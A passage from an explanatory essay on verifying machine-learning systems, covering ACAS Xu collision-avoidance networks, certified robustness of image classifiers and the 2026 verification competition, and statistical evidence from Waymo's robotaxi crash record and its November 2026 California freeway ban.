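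VerticalCAS was more robust, although the proof assumed that the intruder flew level. The proof still failed when pilots took up to three seconds to respond, because the networks could keep reversing their advice. It held again after a rule was added to prevent repeated reversals.

These results are compatible with Bak and Tran's collisions, most of which involved an intruder much faster than the unmanned aircraft. Bak and Tran also tested the ACAS Xu networks at Julian and Kochenderfer's two fixed speeds, and proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. In 32 minutes, they also proved it safe with the unmanned aircraft at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at any permitted speed, but they found a collision when the unmanned aircraft flew at 964 feet per second. The proofs apply to the rounded system, so a manufacturer relying on them would have to build the rounding into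 the aircraft.

A partial proof can still be useful. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) analysed the 45-network design with both aircraft at the same altitude, fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second, and an intruder first detected at 8,000 feet. After about 12 days of computing, they proved safety for 90.3% of the starting situations. The rest might or might not be dangerous. Most of the difficult ones had the intruder approaching from ahead on the left or right, where the proven share fell to about 75%. Clavière and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter starts in an unproven situation.

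### Safety Nets: a network with a table of its mistakes

The table gives the right output for every grid point, so engineers can also find all the points where a network disagrees with it and store the correct outputs for those points. In this design, called a Safety Net, the aircraft's computer checks the stored list first and runs the network only if the situation isn't there.

Its inventors published the method in 2021. They divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used Reluplex and other tools to try to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Any box without a proof went into the stored list. They tested only cases where the aircraft were at the same altitude and flying at fixed speeds.

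In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built the first open-source versions, for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They replaced the boxes with a simpler check, running each network on every grid point. In flight, the computer would round each situation to the nearest grid point. This guarantees that the network matches the table at the grid points, but not that rounding is safe between them. The original systems interpolate between neighbouring points, so they can behave differently from the rounded version in those gaps.

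The horizontal networks matched the table at 99.65% of points on average, and the vertical ones at 97.77%. The complete horizontal system takes 4.76 MiB and the vertical one 223 MiB, almost all of it for the stored list. On a desktop processor, the horizontal system answers in 20 millionths of a second and the vertical one in 46 millionths, far less than the one second available.

With this design, the network's accuracy affects only how much memory the system needs. Even a very bad network would be safe to use in the sense that the stored list would correct all its mistakes at the grid points, so people don't need to understand or trust the network.

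However, the memory saving is less impressive than it looks. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the full ACAS X design, which needs 4 GiB or more, but their simplified systems have much smaller tables. Their networks also output only the best instruction, without scores for the alternatives, so a plain list with one byte of advice for each grid point would do the same job. The list would take about 2 MB for the horizontal system and 36 MB for the vertical one, in both cases less memory than the Safety Nets use.

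Christensen and colleagues expect a more compact format to shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but a plain list could also be shrunk to 18 MB by storing each point in half a byte. A network might save more on the full ACAS Xu, whose grid would be thousands of times larger, but they have not tried this.

### Decision diagrams: compressing the table without a network

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, question whether the system needs a network at all. They first measured how well five of the ACAS Xu networks reproduce the tables. The networks were right 92% to 99% of the time when the correct output was "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of the time when the aircraft needed to turn. Their overall accuracy can still be high, because most situations need no turn. Some of the mismatch may arise because the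 networks come from an early prototype and the tables from the later operational system.

A binary decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that branches can rejoin. Boniol and colleagues wrote each situation as 30 binary digits, and the diagram branches on one digit at a time. Where two branches would continue identically, the program keeps one copy and points both branches to it. The method suits ACAS Xu because the same advice applies across large regions of neighbouring situations.

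Boniol and colleagues made the diagrams smaller in two ways. They numbered the grid so that neighbouring values differ in only one digit, which makes identical branches more common. They also had the program search for a good order of questions, which reduced one table's diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

The compression discards only the scores. It shrinks each of the five tables from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, for a total of about 12 MB. A table without scores would take about 94 MB, so each diagram is still 30 to 50 times smaller. Boniol and colleagues checked the finished program against every entry in the tables.

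| | Safety Net, horizontal | Safety Net, vertical | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | HorizontalCAS (simplified) | VerticalCAS (simplified) | ACAS Xu, horizontal advice |
| Memory | 4.76 MiB | 223 MiB | about 12 MB |
| Grid points left to a network | 99.65% | 97.77% | none |
| Grid points that match the table | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average time per answer, desktop | 20 µs | 46 µs | 0.45 µs |

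The times come from different computers and programs, so they allow only a rough comparison. Boniol and colleagues also ran the networks and diagrams on the same machines. On a desktop, the networks took 1.6 µs on average, over three times as long as the diagrams. On a small embedded board, the networks took 514 µs and the diagrams took 7.4 µs.

Diagrams also make properties much easier to check. An engineer describes the forbidden situations as another diagram, and the program calculates the overlap between the two, which is a complete list of the violations. If there is no overlap, the property holds at every grid point. The property for which Reluplex found a counterexample holds in the tables, which suggests that the fault came from the network.

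Several of the other properties fail in the tables themselves. Boniol and colleagues see this as a conflict with the earlier proofs, and ask whether the table or the list of properties should count as the correct specification. The conflict seems smaller than they suggest. For example, the rule that a close intruder on the left should produce "strong right" fails only after a right turn, and Katz and colleagues had checked it only after "clear of conflict". They had also stated two of the other failed properties in terms of scores, which the diagrams don't contain.

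Leaving out the scores is also the method's main limitation. When several intruders are nearby, ACAS Xu has to combine the scores for each one, so the diagrams work only with a single intruder. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the lowest score would take about 15 more binary digits and make the diagrams much larger.

A diagram with almost half a million nodes is no easier to read than a neural network, even though it belongs to the same family as the small trees that Breiman graded A+ for interpretability. But a computer can check it exactly. Showing that the diagram agrees with the table doesn't prove that the table prevents collisions. Bak and Tran's backward search could test this, since it needs only a program that gives an answer for each rounded situation.

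### The missing aviation standard

Aviation software normally has to comply with DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Clavière and colleagues explain that neural networks don't fit this standard, which calls for a complete specification of what the software should do and evidence that the software does exactly that. Most networks are specified only by a set of examples, and training doesn't guarantee that a network will get even those right.

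ACAS Xu is unusual in having a complete table, and Christensen and colleagues use this to argue that Safety Nets meet the draft guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The agency asks developers to put a limit on how much worse a network might do on new inputs than on its training data. Statistical limits for large networks are usually too loose to be useful. With a Safety Net, every permitted input is a grid point that the developers have already checked, so the limit is zero. A mammography program could not meet the requirement this way, because nobody can list all possible mammograms with the right answers.

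For machine learning in aircraft more generally, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019. The committee began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a review of the gaps in existing standards, and then started on a new standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe. StandICT.eu's *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists the American version as AS6983, but SAE has since renamed it ARP6983 (ARP stands for "aerospace recommended practice").

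The committee opened a draft for public comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target date for publishing the standard. As of early December 2026, the standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE now gives 31 December as the target date.

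## Image classifiers: what provable robustness costs in accuracy

Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and a table gives the right advice. A network that classifies even tiny colour photographs has thousands of inputs, one for each colour value of each pixel, and nobody can list the right answer for every possible picture. Engineers therefore prove only that small changes to a particular photograph do not alter the network's answer.

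Networks often lack this property. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. Researchers look for such inputs with programs called attacks, which nudge the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, because a better attack might find one.

A network is locally robust at an image x with correct label y if it answers y for every image x′ that satisfies

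|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 lets each one move up or down by two levels. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a program can prove local robustness. It cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

### Bounding a network's output

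The simplest method of proof is interval bound propagation. It starts with each input's possible range and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's value. For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1 in the tiny network that outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which Katz and colleagues used to illustrate Reluplex.

1. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1.
2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1.
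3. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The true maximum is 1, because the output is the absolute value of x. Interval arithmetic gives 2 because it bounds each unit separately, even though both depend on the same x and cannot both reach 1 at once. The bound is correct but loose, and in a deep network the bounds get looser with each layer until they are useless.

Splitting the range at x = 0 fixes this. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. The same holds for x between −1 and 0, with the units swapped. The two halves cover the whole range, so the bound is 1.

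A program can also get the right answer here without splitting, by bounding each unit with a straight line instead of a fixed number. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When the two lines are added, x cancels and the sum is 1. Straight-line bounds include how each unit depends on the input, but they also lose precision in larger networks.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines the two ideas. It bounds the difference between the correct class's score and each rival's score, adjusting the slopes of its lines to tighten the bounds. If the lower bound on every difference is above zero, the proof is complete. Otherwise the program splits a unit into its positive and negative cases and bounds each case separately, processing many cases at once on a graphics processor. It uses only the network's weights, not an explanation of how the network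 recognises a cat, although knowing a network's algorithm can shorten some proofs.

### The 2026 verification competition

Developers compare such tools every year at VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, each about whether a given network meets a given specification. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

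α,β-CROWN won, answering 3,164 questions, or 94%. Nearly a third of the questions came from one benchmark of very small networks, and without it the share is 91%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 92%. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Verification tools have improved much since Reluplex, which took 110 hours to prove one ACAS Xu property for 41 networks. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on these questions and on some of the image benchmarks.

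| Benchmark | Fitted numbers in the network | Inputs | Questions | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

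The number of weights is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of its questions allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers were about 2,000 times smaller and much harder to verify, partly because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The transformer benchmark also excluded images that simple bounds could already handle, so the tool would score above 61.5% on a random sample.

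How much the inputs may vary matters more. α,β-CROWN could check small control networks over their entire range of permitted states because they had only two to six inputs, and it settled all 12 questions. For images, the ranges are tiny. One benchmark lets a robot's camera move by a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 questions. On the traffic signs, where the permitted changes were larger, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and no tool proved any network robust on any image.

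Splitting accounts for much of the leading tools' success. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack, then tries straight-line bounds without any splits. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982, although SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

Verification tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools lost points for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, including 94 cases for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. The highest total, 955, came from a new tool with a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. The organisers usually do not know the right answer to a question, so they detect a false "safe" only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, returned "safe" for all 200 transformer questions, far more than any rival. But the benchmark contains few images with findable counterexamples, so the scoring was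 very unlikely to expose a mistake. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to submit proofs that a separate program can check.

### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Most verification tools treat a network as if it used exact real numbers, but computers round after nearly every step, so the order of the steps can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes to 0 in ordinary double-precision arithmetic if the computer rounds down, but 1 if it subtracts before adding. A different chip or software library may add a network's numbers in a different order from the one the developers used.

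Rounding can also break mathematically obvious properties. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that 32-bit arithmetic sometimes makes SoftSign, an alternative to ReLU, decrease as its input grows, which never happens in exact arithmetic. Such errors are tiny and will rarely change a classification by accident, but an attacker who knows about them could exploit them, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would not reveal them. Engineers can instead try to verify the code that runs the network, but general-purpose software verifiers have so far given many wrong results on such code.

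The competition's organisers had the same problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated a specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could score for proving a property and another for refuting it. In 2026 a counterexample had to violate the specification exactly, on a fixed version of the software, to overturn another tool's proof. This makes the scoring repeatable, but a borderline case might still give a different result on another computer.

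### Training networks to be verifiable

A network can be hard to verify even when its behaviour is simple. One VNN-COMP benchmark contains existing networks rewritten to compute exactly the same outputs with more units whose sign depends on the input. The rewritten networks are harder to verify because the tools must split the proof into more cases.

Developers can push in the other direction during training. In adversarial training, the program attacks each training image and teaches the network to classify the altered version correctly. This makes attacks less successful but leaves the network nearly impossible to verify. In certified training, the program uses interval bounds to compute the worst error that any permitted change might cause, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Recent methods mix the two:

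training loss = α × (upper bound on the worst error) + (1 − α) × (error on the attacked image).

Increasing α usually raises the share of a network's answers that can be proved robust but lowers its accuracy. Interval bounds are the loosest kind, yet they work best for training, probably because they change more smoothly as the weights change.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, improved these methods by having a network learn partly from an adversarially trained "teacher". The table gives the results, averaged over six training runs. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries, and ImageNet64 is the 1,000-class ImageNet collection with the images shrunk. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

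| Data set | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 43.9% | 32.3% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |

De Palma's comparison of teacher and student shows the loss of accuracy most clearly, because both have the same seven-layer design. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher classified 88.2% of images correctly and the student 81.6%. On the first 500 test images, the verification tool could prove 1.2% of the teacher's answers robust, compared with 64.4% of the student's. At 8/255, accuracy was 78.2% for the teacher and 55.1% for the student, while the provable share rose from zero to 35.8%.

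Neither network is easier to understand than the other. The drop in accuracy comes entirely from making proofs possible, so the trade-off is between accuracy and verifiability and doesn't involve interpretability. The teacher had already lost some accuracy to adversarial training, so the gap would be wider if measured from a network trained only for accuracy.

The teacher also did slightly better under attack, at 73.3% versus 70.7% for the student, so tests alone favor the teacher in both respects. The student's only advantage is that no attack of the stated size can succeed on the images with proofs. Whether that is worth the lost accuracy depends on who might attack the network. It would matter more for a malware detector, whose opponents keep inventing new attacks, than for software that sorts holiday photographs.

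The competition report lists newer networks that do slightly better on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 83.5% ordinary and 66.0% certified accuracy. A wider version reached 85.4% ordinary accuracy but only 60.3% certified. α,β-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds on a further 14.3% of the images, so the wider network's true robust accuracy may be higher than 60.3%.

Published figures in this field are probably too high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that researchers commonly choose training settings by checking results on the test images. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose settings on separate images, every method they compared did worse. They also found that much of the apparent progress came from poor tuning of the older methods. With better settings, a method from 2020 gained about five percentage points in ordinary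 accuracy and six in certified accuracy. At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly changed since interval-bound training began, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a basic limit there.

### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Some designers avoid having to search for a proof by limiting how much the network's scores can change as the image changes. Suppose the correct class scores m higher than the next-highest class, and the difference between any two scores can change by at most L for each unit of distance between images. Then no change to the image smaller than m/L can alter the answer. L is called a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that once L is known, certifying an answer takes no more computation than running the network once.

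Nearly every standard network has such a constant, but it is usually far too large to be useful, so designers have to restrict each layer to keep it small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) did this for networks with one to two billion fitted numbers, far larger than any in the competition. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy was up to eight percentage points higher than that of earlier networks of this type. These guarantees measure a change by its total (Euclidean) distance, not by the largest change to any one colour value, so the results are not directly comparable with those in the table.

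### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a statistical guarantee for almost any classifier, whatever its size or design. The program adds random noise to an image many times, asks the network to classify each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely alters the overall collection of noisy copies, so it cannot alter the vote by much either. If p is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and p is above one half, that answer holds for every change of total size less than

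R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses typical settings for CIFAR-10: σ = 0.25 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, 100 noisy copies to pick the class, and another 10,000 to estimate p. With p = 0.99, R is 0.58. An attacker could spread that over all 3,072 colour values and change each by about 2.7 levels out of 255, so the guarantee covers every change permitted at 2/255.

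The guarantee weakens as images get larger. Changing each of VGG-16's 150,528 inputs by two levels produces a total change of about 3.0, but with these settings R cannot exceed about 0.8, even if the classifier gives all 10,000 copies the same label. Stronger noise raises this limit but lowers accuracy, because the pictures become harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a partial remedy, in which an image-generating model removes most of the noise before the picture is classified.

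Smoothing is also slow, since the network must run about 10,000 times for each image. With the settings above, there is up to a one-in-a-thousand chance that unlucky sampling produces a false certificate. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a company that certified the smoothed classifier but deployed the original network to save time would have no guarantee.

### Forests that a program can check quickly

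Tree ensembles such as Breiman's random forests raise the same problem. An attacker who slightly changes one input may flip the answers of several trees at once, and finding the worst combination of flipped answers can take exponential time. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Stefano Calzavara and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by restricting which forests the training program can build.

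Suppose an attacker can raise or lower any input by at most k. The rule is that if two trees test the same input, their thresholds must be more than 2k apart. If k is 1 and one tree tests whether a value is above 40, another may use a threshold of 43 but not 41. From any starting value, the attacker can then cross a threshold in at most one of the two trees. Each input therefore helps the attacker against only one tree, so the program can find each tree's worst output separately and count the votes.

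Checking such a forest takes seconds. The restriction somewhat reduces ordinary accuracy, as certified training does, and it doesn't make the forest any easier to understand.

### What would a proof about pedestrians say?

Local robustness is a weak specification. A tool can prove that a network's answer stays the same for nearly identical pictures, but not that the answer is right. A network that answers "cat" to every picture would pass. Its errors show up only when its answers are compared with the labels on test images, and new photographs in everyday use have no labels.

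A full specification for a pedestrian detector would require it to output "pedestrian" for every image that shows one. To prove that a detector meets this specification, someone would have to define that set of images in terms of pixel values. People recognise these images easily but cannot write down the rule they use, and a program that could decide which images show a pedestrian would itself be a perfect detector.

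Some VNN-COMP benchmarks work around this by using a second network to generate the images. In one, the generator produces an image of a road with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the specification requires the estimate from the network being verified to be close to that distance. The correct answer is known because it was an input to the generator. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 cases, 12 of them by finding a counterexample. But a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that these resemble real roads.

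A specification can also cover inputs that would never occur. Another benchmark tests whether small networks recognise, for example, that a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. It represents each sentence and its paraphrases as lists of 30 numbers, draws the smallest box that contains them, and requires the same answer everywhere inside. The networks failed in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but some of those failures may occur at points that don't correspond to any sentence a person could write.

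An engineer might prove that changing each colour value by up to two levels would not make a pedestrian detector miss the woman in one photograph. If she puts on a dark coat or walks behind a parked car, the pixels change by far more than that, so the engineer has to test whether it still detects her.

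## Driverless cars: what testing on the road can establish

Nobody can define in pixels what every pedestrian looks like, so nobody can prove that a driverless car will detect them all. Developers instead test the cars on the road and count what goes wrong. Human drivers cause few deaths per mile, so a driverless car can go a very long way without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

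### How many miles without a failure

Suppose a car has the same chance p of failing on every trial, where a trial might be one mile, and the trials are independent. Its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials that a car failing at rate p would have only a 5% chance of completing them all:

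(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. A car with a failure rate of p or worse would pass at most one time in twenty. This doesn't mean that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

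Passing this test would show only that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for two harder questions, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
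| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the mileage at which a test would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

A much safer car needs fewer miles, but the formula behind the last row is unreliable for such cars. For a car with a death rate 80% below the human rate, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million needed with no deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a normal approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, and such a car would have an 87% chance of passing a test of that length.

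All these figures depend on the assumptions that the trials are independent, the software stays the same and future driving resembles the test. A robotaxi fleet doesn't fully meet any of them. Every car runs much the same software, so one fault can affect many cars on the same day. Developers also update the software often and keep expanding service to new cities and new kinds of road.

### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

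Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the largest published record. It reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares its crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
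|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals assume that Waymo's crashes are random events and that the benchmark is exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own count. They narrow as Waymo drives more miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) reports a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%. At 271 million miles, the reduction is still 96%, with an interval of about 94% to 98%.

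The larger uncertainty is in the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers build it from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average and counting it once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe. They also add injury crashes that drivers never reported to the police, which federal researchers estimate at 32% of all injury crashes. They cannot adjust for time of day, because the mileage data don't include it.

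The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so it describes average rather than good driving. Insurance claims allow a tougher comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars.

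### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, made its own comparison using federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Companies had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the driverless-system crashes. On this measure, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

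Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Rear-end crashes, which made up 88 of the 183 injury crashes, are also the weakest part of Waymo's own figures.

Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that Austin was the one city where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's later figures for Austin, covering 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes, though that is a different measure.

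The institute had to rely on the companies' own reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify similar reports and found that the text often left out important facts. In 46% of the crashes for which the form named a police agency, the text didn't mention the police and the model classified the crash as not needing to be reported. People reading the same text could make the same mistake, so the 68% may be somewhat too high.

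Jang also measured the effect of empty cars. A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside who could be hurt, and about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. For driverless cars carrying a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap in injury rates.

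Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82%. By a rough calculation, the reduction would still be about 72% if Waymo's 183 injury crashes rose in the proportion Jang found (28 to 44), and about 59% if the correction for unreported human crashes were also dropped. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is strong, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

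### What the mileage shows about deaths

Road testing so far shows very little about the death rate of driverless cars. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's three most serious crashes are in a category that combines serious injuries with deaths. The upper limit on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three crashes was fatal, and 2.9 if each killed one person. The national rate is also a poor benchmark, since it includes freeways and country roads.

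The 95% fall in serious crashes is indirect evidence about deaths, because whatever prevents serious injuries usually prevents deaths too. But a rare fault that appeared only at high speed could kill people without much affecting the injury count.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says constant changes to the cars and software also make it hard to draw firm conclusions from older driving data (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo answers that most of the driving is recent and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes in each group.

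Both points are fair, but how much they matter depends on whether we count injury crashes or deaths. Waymo drove about 15 million miles a month in early 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 57 injury crashes and Waymo about 10, so people would soon notice if a new version were much less safe. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused 0.16 deaths over the same distance, so no version will be in use long enough for anyone to measure its death rate.

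### The freeway closures of November 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. According to Sataua, incidents in May 2026 led to a first restriction, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. It made changes and brought the rides back gradually from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to drive around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

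On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The order covers both passenger rides and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, 2026, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The company told Paoletto that it was working with the department and other state officials to resume freeway driving.

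The 82% reduction covers only city streets, so the ban does not contradict it. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. The institute's study also leaves out freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in those years.

Including freeways would not have exposed the problem either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mile in a hundred was on a freeway and that cars passed an active closure once every 1,000 freeway miles. In 271 million miles they would pass about 2,700 closures. If they wrongly entered one in ten, there would be about 270 dangerous entries, and if one entry in fifty caused an injury crash, there would be about five more injury crashes. Waymo's total would rise from 183 to 188, and the reduction would still round to 82%.

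Crash counts also miss failures that hurt nobody. Waymo says the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they add nothing to any row of the table. Such failures could still be dangerous, because workers may well be on foot inside a closure.

A test of how the cars handle closures has to count closures rather than miles. If the cars passed 3,000 closures without entering any, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in a thousand. That is far more manageable than driving 275 million miles, but the 3,000 closures would have to vary as much as real ones do, because sending three cars past the same badly placed row of cones is closer to one trial than to three.

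### Safety cases, simulation and staged release

A developer needs evidence about closures before the cars encounter them. It can organise this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer breaks that overall claim into smaller claims about particular hazards and attaches evidence to each. Waymo describes its top-level claim as the absence of unreasonable risk, and says it tests every new combination of software and hardware against set criteria before release. After release, it uses the crash record to check whether the process worked.

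A safety case lets a reviewer examine the evidence for the claim about construction zones, which an average would not reveal. But it can still omit a hazard or rely on weak evidence about one. California is in effect demanding a better safety case for freeways, since the restriction stays until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Some of the evidence comes from simulation, where a developer can repeat a rare situation thousands of times. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. People had caused all of these crashes, so the result doesn't cover mistakes that only a computer would make.

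Other simulations generate ordinary traffic and record the crashes that occur. *TeraSim* (2025) reports that Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed once every 240 miles over about 6,000 runs, roughly 2,000 times the rate for human drivers. The researchers gave the software the true positions of all objects and the state of the traffic lights, so the runs tested its decisions but not its perception. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are, since they may be more or less careful than real ones.

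Staged release limits the harm from faults that simulation misses. Waymo tests on closed courses first, then on public roads in phases, as Paoletto describes. The early stages can reveal common faults but not rare ones. A million miles without an injury crash shows only that the crash rate is below about three per million miles, slightly below the human benchmark of 3.77.

### One network or several parts that engineers can check

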